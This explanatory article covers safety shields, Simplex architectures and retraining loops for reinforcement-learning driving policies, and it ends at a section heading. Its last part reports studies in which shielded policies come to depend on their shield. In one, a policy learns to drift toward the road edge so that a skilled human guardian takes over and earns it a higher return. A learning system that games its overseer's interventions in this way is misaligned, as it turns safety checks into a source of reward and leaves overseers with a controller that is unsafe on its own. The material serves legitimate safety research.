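# Safety shields and retraining in reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles

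## Reinforcement learning, shields and the retraining loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train driving policies, which are functions, usually neural networks, that turn a vehicle's observations into steering, throttle and braking. A policy that drives well can still occasionally choose a dangerous action. A safety shield is a separate component that checks every action the policy proposes and replaces any that fail a safety test.

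Each replacement also leaves a record of a mistake that did no harm. Engineers can train the policy further on these records while the shield stays on, hoping that it will drive better and trigger the shield less often. But a policy that trains behind a shield may instead come to rely on it and trigger it more often.

### A car and a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a delivery van is parked in its lane 40 metres ahead. Software sends the car a command every tenth of a second. At each step, the *state* is everything relevant about the situation, including the car's speed and position, its distance from the van and any oncoming traffic. The *action* is the command for that step, such as braking, holding speed or steering out of the lane. The situation then changes to a new state, and the software receives a *reward*, a number that rates the step by the designers'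 standards. They might give 1 for every step of progress and −100 for a collision, which ends the drive.

Training maximises the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If the car holds its speed, it hits the van at the fortieth step. With γ = 0.9, the penalty shrinks to about −1.6 in the sum, so the drive that ends in a crash scores 8.2, against 10 for a drive that steers round the van and carries on. With γ = 0.99, the same two drives score −35 and 100. The designers' rewards are the same in both cases, but with the lower γ a crash four seconds away has little effect on the score.

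A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and a learned policy is one that training has produced. A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a given state if the car follows a given policy from there on. The same 40 metres at the same speed have a lower value under a policy that always brakes late. The action-value function, usually written Q(s, a), estimates the return for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn these estimates from experience and shift the policy towards actions with higher values. Each record of this experience holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and some algorithms keep these records in a *replay buffer*.

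Learning from experience is dangerous on a road. An untrained policy has no reliable estimate of what happens if the car holds its speed five metres from a van, and the algorithm improves its estimates by trying actions, which is called exploration. A simulator can be restarted after a crash, but on a street the penalty of −100 comes only after a real collision. The danger remains after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that penalties make unsafe actions rarer but do not guarantee that a policy never picks one, even after exploration stops. Streets also present more situations than any training run will cover.

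### Before the choice or after it

A shield must keep the car in recoverable states, which are those from which a simple, trusted backup controller can still keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but the shield must treat its state as unsafe because no controller can prevent the crash.

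*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places where a shield can act. Before the policy chooses, the shield can remove unsafe actions from its options, such as "hold speed" when the car is close to the van. Alternatively, the shield can check the action after the policy chooses it and substitute a safe one only if the chosen action is unsafe.

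A shield that acts before the policy chooses leaves the final decision with the policy, and several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Such a list is easy to draw up when the car has eight possible headings, as in a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, but much less natural when steering and braking vary continuously. A shield that acts after the choice works with almost any policy, including a finished one that no longer learns, because the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, however, it can slow exploration, and it weakens the link between the action the policy chose and the reward that followed. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested a partial remedy in which the policy ranks actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

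The shield's position also affects what engineers can learn from the logs for retraining. When the shield acts after the policy chooses, each step has a *proposed action* and an *executed action*, and a step where the shield makes them differ is an *override*. The override rate, which is the share of such steps, roughly measures how much correcting the policy needs. When the shield acts before the choice, it removes unsafe actions from the options, so the override rate is always zero, even if the policy would often choose unsafe actions without the shield. To retrain from mistakes, engineers must then also log what the policy would have chosen from the full set of actions.

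In an early simulation of shielded driving, a car with eight possible headings learned to circle a block clockwise on a map of 480 by 480 pixels, moving three pixels per step. The car never crashed with a shield, and it learned faster than it did without one. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training. However, the walls did not move, and the program computed the shield's input from the car's exact position. A shield on a real car can keep it out of every state that the shield's model marks as a collision, but this protection depends on the accuracy of the model and sensors, and can fail if a camera does not recognise a van.

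### Whose actions can the algorithm learn from?

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in which actions they can learn from, and the difference decides what an engineer can do with an override.

An *on-policy* algorithm, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns only from actions that the current version of the policy has just chosen. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. It then collects a fresh batch, because the update has changed the policy that produced the old one. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from stored actions, including those of earlier versions of the policy or of a different controller. Deep Q-learning and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous commands such as steering angles, are both off-policy. They estimate the action-value function, and a record that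 braking in a certain state led to a certain reward and next state is valid whichever controller chose to brake, so they keep such records in a replay buffer.

When the policy proposes holding speed and the shield brakes instead, an off-policy algorithm can learn from the braking as recorded. It can also learn from a synthetic sample that pairs the proposed action with the result a simulator computes for it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses DDPG partly because it accepts disconnected samples of what the policy would have done while another controller was driving. However, a buffer full of emergency stops holds little evidence about the value of passing a van instead of stopping behind it.

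Shielding is harder to handle with an on-policy algorithm, because the policy did not choose the braking, and logging it as the policy's action makes the update incorrect. One consistent solution is to treat the shield as part of the environment. The log then always records the proposed action, and the outcome is whatever the shielded car did next. Alshiekh and colleagues used this view to argue that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with a shield, as long as the shield's way of replacing actions stays fixed. Neural networks of the size needed for driving, however, rarely come with a convergence proof even without a shield. The algorithm also converges to a good policy for a shielded car, which may freely propose unsafe actions because they never reduce its reward.

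### Where the idea came from

Pairing an advanced controller with a trusted one is an older idea than deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wrote for factories and defence systems whose operators kept outdated software because an upgrade might stop everything. In one of their anecdotes, a research department has found a better production process, but the line manager does not want it because the last change to the control code shut the process down completely. Their Simplex architecture let unproven software run on live equipment with a trusted safety unit between them. They demonstrated it on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software on the spot, even with bugs. They reported that the audience could improve the balancing but could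 not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe the current design as a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them drives. The safe controller corresponds to the backup controller in a shielded car. Safety depends on this controller, but Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, object that much of the literature assumes it is correct. They write that the guarantees no longer hold if nobody has verified it.

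Mechanisms of this kind, which engineers also call *run-time assurance* or *safety filters*, can override a human as well as a machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up. The system worked the same way whoever or whatever was flying. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes. Retraining relies on this because it changes the controller constantly.

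Shields in the narrower sense came out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Researchers there had been computing shields automatically from written safety specifications since about 2015. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the technique to reinforcement learning in a 2017 paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* dates the field from 2018. The shield in the 2017 paper corrects one action at a time, and the policy regains control at the next step. Simplex hands over control for a longer period, so its design has to specify when that period ends. In the original design, the high-performance controller stayed off after a dangerous command until a person switched it on again.

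Phan and colleagues closed that gap in 2019 with their Neural Simplex Architecture. Its high-performance controller is a neural network that keeps training while the backup controller is in control, then regains control according to a rule. They tested the design on simulated systems, including an artificial pancreas and a rover in a field of obstacles.

### Once round the loop

These pieces form a cycle, shown here for the car when it is ten metres short of the van and still at full speed.

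1. The learned policy observes the state and proposes to hold speed.
2. The shield checks whether the backup controller could still rescue the car after that action. If the backup controller is a plain emergency brake, the check compares the braking distance with the gap.
3. The car executes an action. Here the proposal fails, so the backup controller brakes and the step counts as an override. On some research vehicles a *guardian*, a human or a trained expert policy, does this job without a formal safety proof.
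4. The system records the state, the proposed and the executed action, and what followed. If the backup controller keeps control for a while, the learned policy can run on in *shadow mode*: it computes what it would do, and the car ignores it.
5. A training algorithm updates the policy from the records, either on board while the backup controller drives or elsewhere at a later date.
6. Control goes back to the learned policy when a *return condition* holds. This condition has to be stricter than a bare pass at step 2, or the car will flip back and forth between its controllers, and Nesti and colleagues warn that such alternation can itself make a system unstable.
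7. The developers decide whether the updated policy may replace the old one for good. One piece of evidence is a *shield-off test*, normally in simulation, in which the policy drives with nothing to catch its mistakes.

### Two questions of trust

Two decisions in this loop are easy to confuse. The first is whether the policy may drive at this moment. It depends on the present state, must be made within a fraction of a second, and can change at the next step. The second is whether this version of the policy should be given more authority, such as a higher speed, busier streets or a less cautious shield. It depends on a record of many drives and tests, and people can take weeks to make it. Passing the momentary checks isn't enough to justify more authority, because even a badly trained policy passes them all on an empty street. A policy with an excellent record still needs those checks, since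 it may be about to hit the van.

In the Simplex design of 1995, a new software unit received live data and computed commands before it took over, while the system monitored its output without using it. The system switched from the old unit to the new one only after that output had settled. Sha and colleagues also expected operators to reduce some of the run-time safeguards as the risk from a component fell, a decision that involves judging the version and its history.

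The Neural Simplex Architecture checks only the current situation. The retrained network resumes driving as soon as the return condition holds, and nobody tests the new version first, apart from a short simulated look-ahead in some of the case studies. Phan and colleagues can accept this because their safety argument depends on the check and the backup controller, whatever the network does. The argument no longer holds if someone loosens the check because the policy has improved. Safety then depends partly on the policy itself, so its developers need evidence about that specific version, which the momentary checks were not designed to provide.

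## How a shield decides to override the driving policy

A shield needs an exact definition of the recoverable states and a way to tell whether a proposed command could take the vehicle out of them.

### The recoverable set

Phan and colleagues define the recoverable set of a backup controller as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the backup controller drives. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, and β(s) is the backup controller's action there, then every state s in the recoverable set R satisfies

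f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

The shield overrides a proposed action a whenever f(s, a) could lie outside R, and applies β(s) instead. A car that starts inside R then stays inside it, because the shield accepts only actions that lead to a state in R, and β(s) leads to a state in R by definition. Retraining the policy does not affect this argument, but an error in f, the model of how the car moves, can invalidate it.

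The recoverable set R depends on the backup controller. A controller that can only brake has a smaller recoverable set than one that can also steer around an obstacle, so its shield overrides the policy earlier. The shield must reject every action that would take the car out of R. It may also reject some harmless actions, which only makes the ride slower or less comfortable.

### A parked van 29.2 metres ahead

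Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its backup controller brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops. A parked van is 29.2 metres ahead, the car must stop at least 2 metres short of it, and the shield checks a command every 0.1 seconds. Braking from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 25 metres at the car's current speed. For each command, the shield adds the distance the car would cover during the 0.1-second step, the braking distance from its speed at the end of the step, and the 2-metre margin.

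| Command for 0.1 s | Distance in the step | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Total with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 25.0 m | 29.0 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 25.5 m | 29.5 m |

The shield allows coasting because it fits within 29.2 metres. Accelerating does not fit, so the shield overrides it, even though the car would still be 27 metres from the van at the end of the step.

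If the car coasts, the van is 27.2 metres away at the next check. Another step of coasting would again need 29.0 metres, so the shield now overrides coasting too. Full braking needs 27.0 metres, which leaves 20 centimetres to spare.

### Testing a single step

Phan and colleagues list three ways to run the test. The one that needs the least computation uses only the current state. Engineers shrink the recoverable set in advance by the most that a command can change the state in one step, and the shield overrides every proposal once the car is outside the smaller set. In the example, the car has a margin of 2.2 metres (29.2 minus 25 minus 2), and one step of acceleration uses up 2.5 metres. If 2 m/s² is the car's maximum acceleration, the car is already outside the smaller set, and the shield brakes even when the policy proposes to coast.

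A one-step simulation is more exact. It uses a model of the car to compute the next state from the current state and the proposed action, then checks whether the next state is in R. The table above shows such a simulation. This method works only if the model predicts a single next state.

Where gusts, an uneven road or other drivers can change the outcome, the shield computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state that could follow the action, and requires all of them to be recoverable. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the safe commands in this way:

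A_safe(s) = { a : Reach(s, a) ⊆ R }

Here Reach(s, a) is the reachable set after one step. The output is a set of permitted commands, so the shield can choose among them when it has to replace a command.

### Road users who move

Reachable sets matter most for other vehicles, since nobody knows what their drivers will do. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s². It could be 16 to 21 metres further on after one second, and 24 to 44 metres after two. The width of this range grows with the square of the time, so a shield that must avoid every possible position soon leaves little road for the car to use.

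*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, describes a shield for lane changes. The shield removes any planned motion that overlaps with space that other road users might occupy. If no safe plan remains, a verified fail-safe controller takes over.

Following a car in a single lane is simpler, because the worst case is obvious: the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, turned this into a formula and proved it correct with KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about physical systems. For a car that will still be moving at the next check, and that is not already braking harder than it can count on, the command is safe if

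x + v²/(2b) + d + L < x′ + v′²/(2b′)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the shielded car, and x′ and v′ those of the car ahead. L is the length of a car. The brakes enter unequally: b is the weakest full braking that the shielded car can count on, while b′ is the hardest braking of which the other car is capable. The term d covers what happens before the next check, at most T seconds away, if the policy's acceleration is a:

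d = (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

With the numbers from the van example, d is 2.00 metres for coasting and 2.51 for accelerating, as in the table. The proof holds for a trip of any length. It also shows that the shielded car needs a larger gap when its braking is uncertain. If both cars drive at 20 m/s and both are certain to brake at 8 m/s², the two stopping distances cancel out. If the shielded car can count on only 6 m/s², it needs an extra 8.3 metres of gap.

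### Limits on the rate of approach

A shield that intervenes only at the last moment brakes at full force. A *control barrier function* can make it intervene sooner and more gently. It is a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the shield permits a command only if h does not fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

In this formula, γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses, unrelated to the discount factor. Close to the edge, h is small, so the shield allows only a slow approach.

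For the parked van, h is the spare distance, 2.2 metres. Coasting reduces it at 20 m/s, and accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces it at 25 m/s. With γ = 10 per second, h may fall by at most 22 m/s, so the shield allows coasting but overrides accelerating, as before. With γ = 3, the limit is 6.6 m/s, so the shield also overrides coasting and requires braking of at least 5.4 m/s². At this setting, it would have begun to slow a coasting car 33.7 metres from the van.

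*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) uses 3 as the default for a car inside the safe set in motorway traffic, and sets the upper limit at one divided by the time step, which is 10 here. Its shield has separate barrier functions for the vehicles ahead and behind, the lane or road edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. Each one becomes a linear inequality in the steering and acceleration commands. The shield then finds a command that satisfies them all by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

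### Looking further ahead

Checking several steps ahead does not by itself make the car safer. A car that coasts towards the van for one second covers 20 metres without hitting anything, but it then has 9.2 metres left and needs 25 to stop. A collision-free plan is acceptable only if it also ends in a state from which the car can stay safe.

Wang and Althoff build this requirement into the test. The policy's action generates an intended trajectory, and the shield looks for a fail-safe trajectory that leads from it into an *invariably safe set*, where the car can remain safe indefinitely as long as others obey the traffic rules. Reachable sets represent the space that other vehicles might occupy on the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, adapts such sets to lane changes and junctions in cities.

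A shield can also use a horizon to predict what the policy will do. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) have the shield follow the policy's own choices for N steps and intervene if any state it could reach fails the test. This lets the shield act before the policy reaches a state it can't safely leave, but it requires more computation. They tested the method in grid worlds, which are simulations on a board with a finite number of squares. Dense traffic would be much harder.

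### Two lane-changing monitors

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, a system for simulated motorway driving. A policy trained by reinforcement learning handles lane changes in dense traffic, and a verified switching unit hands control to a backup controller when its safety conditions fail. The backup controller calculates *velocity obstacles*, the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision with each nearby vehicle, and picks a velocity outside them, so it can do more than brake. Chen and colleagues report that the car stayed safe in every simulation without driving any worse.

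In *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control for Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2022) used the same architecture in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. They varied the volume of traffic and found that the car kept much of its efficiency.

Both groups proved that their switching logic is correct. The proofs apply to traffic that fits their assumptions, and the simulators could do little to test whether real drivers fit them.

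### What the car does instead

After the shield rejects a command, the car needs a replacement. Suppose the policy in the van example can brake, coast or accelerate, and it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the backup controller takes over fully, it brakes at 8 m/s². If the shield can choose any value, the nearest safe action is to accelerate at about 0.78 m/s², which uses exactly the available distance. If the shield chooses the policy's next-best safe action, the car might coast. All three replacements keep the car in the recoverable set, but they would feel noticeably different to a passenger.

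A takeover is the easiest to justify because engineers have to verify only one controller and the shield does not search for an alternative action. But it discards the policy's action entirely.

A shield can choose the nearest safe action by minimising ‖a − a_proposed‖ over the safe set. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this action projection. It interferes least at the current step, but it tends to leave the car on the boundary of the safe region. After accelerating at 0.78 m/s², the car has no safety margin left, and only full braking will pass the next check. Jin and colleagues warn that shields that wait until the last moment to intervene can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck there and never finish its task.

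Taking the next action on the policy's list preserves some of what the policy has learned about good driving. This approach suits a policy that chooses among a few actions, and the designer has to fix in advance how many the policy should rank. When the check in Jin and colleagues' method fails, the shield simulates many possible continuations, including its own corrections. It uses the results to update a temporary copy of the action values, then chooses an action from the updated values. Braking in a way that leads to a dead end therefore scores worse than braking in a way that leaves a way round.

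Prebet and colleagues compared a takeover with a rule that picks the permitted action with the highest probability under the policy. In 1,000 simulated drives behind a car that braked hard, both rules prevented every crash and earned an average reward of 16.47. The car coasted in 6.3% of time steps under the second rule and never under the takeover. Hard braking is nearly always the right answer in that test, so the results are weak evidence about traffic where the choice of replacement action could matter more. The replacement rule also affects what a policy learns during training, and so whether it comes to depend on the shield.

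### Guardians and the blocked overtaking manoeuvre

A human guardian, such as a safety driver, has no formula for the recoverable set and takes over when the situation looks wrong. A shield can also query a trained expert policy at every step, but then someone has to define when the expert's action should replace the driving policy's.

The simplest rule is to override on disagreement. In one version, the guardian takes over if the learned policy gives too low a probability to the actions that the guardian would choose:

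E[log π(a | s)] < ε, with a drawn from the guardian

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, explain the problem with having a guardian take over whenever it disagrees with the learned policy. When a car is behind a slow vehicle, for example, the policy may try to overtake while the cautious guardian would stay behind. The guardian takes over at every attempt, so the car never overtakes, however clear the road is, and the policy never collects data from a completed manoeuvre. A mediocre guardian thus limits the policy to roughly the guardian's own level of performance.

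Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), overrides on estimated value. The guardian intervenes only if

V(s) − E[Q(s, a)] > ε, with a drawn from the learned policy

V(s) is the return if the guardian drives from now on, and Q(s, a) is the return if the car first takes the policy's action and the guardian drives afterwards. Suppose V is 50 and ε is 1. On an empty road, Q for pulling out might be 49.5, because the guardian could always steer back in, so the policy keeps control. With a lorry approaching, Q might be 20, so the guardian takes over. The policy can complete an overtaking manoeuvre as long as the guardian's estimate of Q is no more than ε below V at each step.

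Xue and colleagues prove that the return under shared control is at least

J(guardian) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ)

where J is the expected return, γ is again the discount factor and β is the rate of intervention, weighted by how strongly the two policies disagree. The corresponding bound for overriding on disagreement contains (1 − γ)² in the denominator. For γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 10,000 in place of 100, so the guarantee is much looser.

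These bounds depend on the guardian's own performance, so if the guardian sometimes crashes, the safety bound for training allows crashes too. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods*, distinguishes hard guarantees, which always hold under the model, from probabilistic guarantees and from soft constraints, which make a policy safer only in expectation. TS2C falls in the last group because its bounds apply to averages.

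Another weakness is the value estimates, which TS2C learns from drives by the guardian itself, with random noise added to its actions so that the car visits more situations. Even with this noise, a guardian that never overtakes will produce few examples of overtaking, so the estimates are least reliable for the manoeuvre that the method should permit. A formal shield would also let the car overtake if it could prove that there was a way back. It does not assess whether overtaking is worthwhile, which is probably an advantage for a safety component.

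### When the assumptions are wrong

If the road in the parked-van example is wet, the car can brake at only 6 m/s², but the shield's checks still use 8 m/s². Coasting therefore passes every check while there is still room to stop. The shield brakes fully only when the van is 27.2 metres away, and the car hits the van at about 8.6 m/s.

Friction also limits braking on a dry road, because tyres share their grip between braking and cornering. Wang's model requires the combined acceleration to stay below a fixed maximum:

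√(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ a_max

If a car's total acceleration is limited to 8 m/s², cornering at 5 m/s² leaves 6.2 m/s² for braking. Its braking distance from 20 m/s is 32 metres, compared with 25 metres on a straight road, so a shield that ignores the bend overestimates the recoverable set.

Perception errors affect the shield through the state it receives. Phan and colleagues assume that the shield has access to the full state and concede that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. A small error in the measured distance only uses up some of the margin, but even a short delay can exceed it. If the data are 0.2 seconds old, a car at 20 m/s is 4 metres closer to the van than the shield calculates, which is twice the margin in the example. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and in CARLA,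 a realistic driving simulator.

If another car cuts in illegally and leaves too small a gap, no command may satisfy all of Wang's constraints. The shield then relaxes them in order. It first drops the full safe distance to the car behind and requires only that the two cars do not collide. If that is not enough, it allows a slower return to the safe set, though still the fastest the optimisation can find. The aim is what Wang calls legal safety, which protects against accidents as long as everyone else follows the traffic rules. However, Wang admits that the assumed limit on how other vehicles move sideways is not formally correct.

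### The highway-env inconsistencies

Prebet and colleagues ran into several such errors at once. They worked with highway-env, an open simulator of motorway traffic in which researchers train driving policies. It did not match the written specification they used, which came from a 2025 case study and described how cars in the simulator should behave.

The strangest mismatch was that braking slows the car in the specification, but the "brake" command in the case study's configuration only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A separate controller then adjusted the car's speed to match the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. A shield that relied on this command in an emergency could drive the car into the obstacle.

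The specification also allowed for brakes that deliver less than their maximum force, but the simulator always supplied the maximum. The other simulated cars seldom braked hard, so policies did not learn to expect hard braking. The simulator also sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. One of the shields that Prebet and colleagues tested is designed to act only while the world behaves as its model predicts. These deviations would have switched it off in most situations, so the researchers had to loosen that condition before using it.

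They then chose a configuration with a true brake command and trained a new neural network. When the car ahead braked hard, the network crashed without a shield in 996 of 1,000 drives, all of which began in recoverable states. It never crashed with either shield.

A second network, trained in traffic with frequent emergency braking, did not crash in 1,000 drives even without a shield. Prebet and colleagues still found 11,059 regions in which it chose an unsafe action when they searched its entire range of inputs with a verification tool. Simulations started from examples in these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

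In 181 of the ordinary cases and 40 of the braking ones, the car crashed even if it braked at full force, which the proof had ruled out. These spurious collisions occurred because the simulator moves cars forward in coarse time steps, and they disappeared when the steps were finer. Prebet and colleagues mostly blame the simulator, but they acknowledge that in other projects the formal model may be at fault, and that there may be no documentation to show which is wrong.

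### Excessive caution

Designers can protect a shield against all of these errors by assuming the worst about everything, but the car then hardly moves. Krasowski gives the example of a city junction where, under a loose specification, standing still is the only action the shield can verify as safe.

A poor estimate of the recoverable set has a similar effect. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a Husky, a four-wheeled research robot, that had to follow a path without straying more than 0.9 metres from it. The system met this requirement in simulation. However, the computed safe set was small, and the backup controller had to stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover, so the better controller was often idle unnecessarily.

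One remedy is to treat distant dangers less strictly than immediate ones. The monitor in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) checks short-term and long-term safety together and tolerates a temporary violation of the long-term condition. Another is to start with a small safe set and enlarge it as evidence comes in. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) splits the driving data into two parts, using one to propose a larger set and the other to certify it with a probabilistic guarantee. Without the split, the same data that made a set look safe by chance would also certify it. The algorithm keeps the old shield unless the new one passes.

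### When the vehicle changes

A shield that was correct when approved can become wrong later as brakes wear or engineers fit heavier batteries or different tyres. Engineers could design for the worst case from the start, but a shield built for braking at 4 m/s² would allow 50 metres for a stop from 20 m/s, even when the car could stop in 25.

Stolz and colleagues propose linking the shield to the other engineering models of the vehicle. If someone changes the braking force or the mass in one model, a rule copies the new value into the shield's formulas. The learned policy has no parameter for braking force or mass that engineers could edit. They can only measure how well the policy drives with the new shield and, if it drives too poorly, fine-tune it, retrain it from scratch or redesign it.

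The shield was tested on a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The policy set the vehicle's driving or braking force and its turning rate. The shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v is its speed towards the obstacle and F is the braking force. When the policy's command failed the shield's safety check, the vehicle executed the nearest safe command instead.

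Stolz and colleagues trained five policies with the shield on, at a mass of 1 and with braking and driving forces of 2. They then varied both forces between 0.5 and 3.5 and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6, and ran every policy for 100 episodes in each setting. The real braking distance is four times the old shield's estimate at the lowest braking force and 1.6 times the estimate at the highest mass.

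With the outdated shield, the unicycle collided with obstacles, mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. The updated shield prevented collisions across the whole range of brake strengths and masses. It intervened more often when the brakes were weak, so the policy reached the goal less often than it did with stronger brakes.

Retraining the policy mattered less than updating the shield. Stolz and colleagues tried fine-tuning for 200,000 further steps and, separately, training from scratch for two million. Both improved driving when the available driving force had increased, but made little difference in many other settings. The task is simple, and Stolz and colleagues expect larger effects in more complex vehicles. The experiment supports updating the shield first after a change to the vehicle, then checking whether the policy needs retraining.

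The override rate was a poor guide to that second decision. When the vehicle was lighter or its drive was stronger, the shield intervened more often, but the policies performed as well as before or better. Stolz and colleagues found the median reward per episode more informative and recommend combining it with task-specific measures, such as how often the vehicle reaches its goal.

In the simulation, the updated shield received the exact new values for mass and force. On a road, when the brakes wear, the shield keeps using the old braking distance until somebody measures them and updates the engineering models.

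## Why a policy can come to depend on its shield

A learned policy depends on its shield if it drives less safely or completes fewer trips without the shield than with it. Shielded training can produce this dependence in four ways. They often occur together, but each has its own cause, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Credit for the shield's braking

Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s and the parked van is 27.2 metres ahead. The policy can coast, accelerate or brake fully. The shield rejects the first two and brakes fully instead, so the car does the same thing whatever the policy proposes. The next state and the reward are the same too. If the log records the proposed action, all three proposals end up with the same estimated value:

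Q(s, accelerate) = Q(s, coast) = Q(s, brake)

Training then creates no preference for braking. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the policy's proposal at 27 metres depends on what it has learned in similar states. At 40 metres, holding speed passed every check and earned a reward for progress, so the policy is likely to propose holding speed at 27 metres too. Without the shield, the car would then hit the van.

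### Crashes that never enter the data

An off-policy algorithm avoids this false credit if the log records the braking that the car actually did, but the data still contain no example of a car that accelerated at 27 metres and crashed. The network therefore estimates the value of accelerating there by extrapolating from situations where accelerating was harmless.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. For each available move, their shield computed the probability of a safety violation within the next few steps and blocked moves that were too risky compared with the safest one. The agent used deep Q-learning and chose only among the remaining moves, so it never received credit for a move that the shield had made. It also never received the negative rewards that teach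 an unshielded agent to avoid dangerous moves.

The shielded agents performed better during training in every case. In most experiments, however, the policies trained without a shield behaved more safely after training than those trained with one. Könighofer and colleagues also tried "informed" shields, which gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked move. Policies trained this way still tended to be less safe than those trained without a shield, so the missing penalties cannot fully explain the difference. The researchers write that their results suggest an agent trained with a shield also needs one afterwards.

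### Too little practice near danger

A shield also changes which states the policy visits. The control barrier function described earlier, with γ = 3, starts to slow a coasting car 33.7 metres from the van, so the training drives contain fast driving only far from the van and slow driving close to it. With the shield off, one late reaction can put the car 30 metres from the van at 20 m/s. Full braking would still prevent a collision, but the network has never received this combination of distance and speed as an input. Its output there is therefore unreliable, even if the log is accurate and a penalty discourages overrides.

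### Provoking a skilled guardian

When the guardian drives better than the policy, an unsafe proposal can lead to a higher return than a safe one. Suppose the policy would collect a return of 30 on the road ahead, a human guardian would collect 50, and the guardian takes over whenever the car drifts towards the edge. Proposing to stay in the lane then leads to a return of 30, while proposing to drift leads to nearly 50, so a policy trained to maximise return will learn to drift. An emergency brake creates much less of this incentive, because a stopped car receives no reward for progress.

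Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, produced this behaviour in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads. A human with a steering wheel took over when the car was about to do something dangerous. Their method, HACO, uses no reward from the simulator. At each takeover it raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the human rejected, then passes these values back to the states that led to the takeover. States in which the human is likely to take over can therefore acquire high values.

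The complete method subtracts a penalty for human takeovers, and its policy reached the destination in 83% of test drives without the human. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the car learned to drive straight towards the road boundary, and the human rescued it each time during training. In the tests, it kept leaving the road and never reached its destination.

With a cruder penalty, fixed at 1 for every takeover, the car instead learned to stay at its starting point, where nobody has to take over. Li and colleagues attribute this to human reaction time, because the penalty can come late and fall on an action that was already correcting the mistake. They ran these variants only once, with one human subject, so the exact scores mean little. The drive towards the boundary is still what one would expect from the arithmetic of the takeovers.

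### Testing the same policy twice

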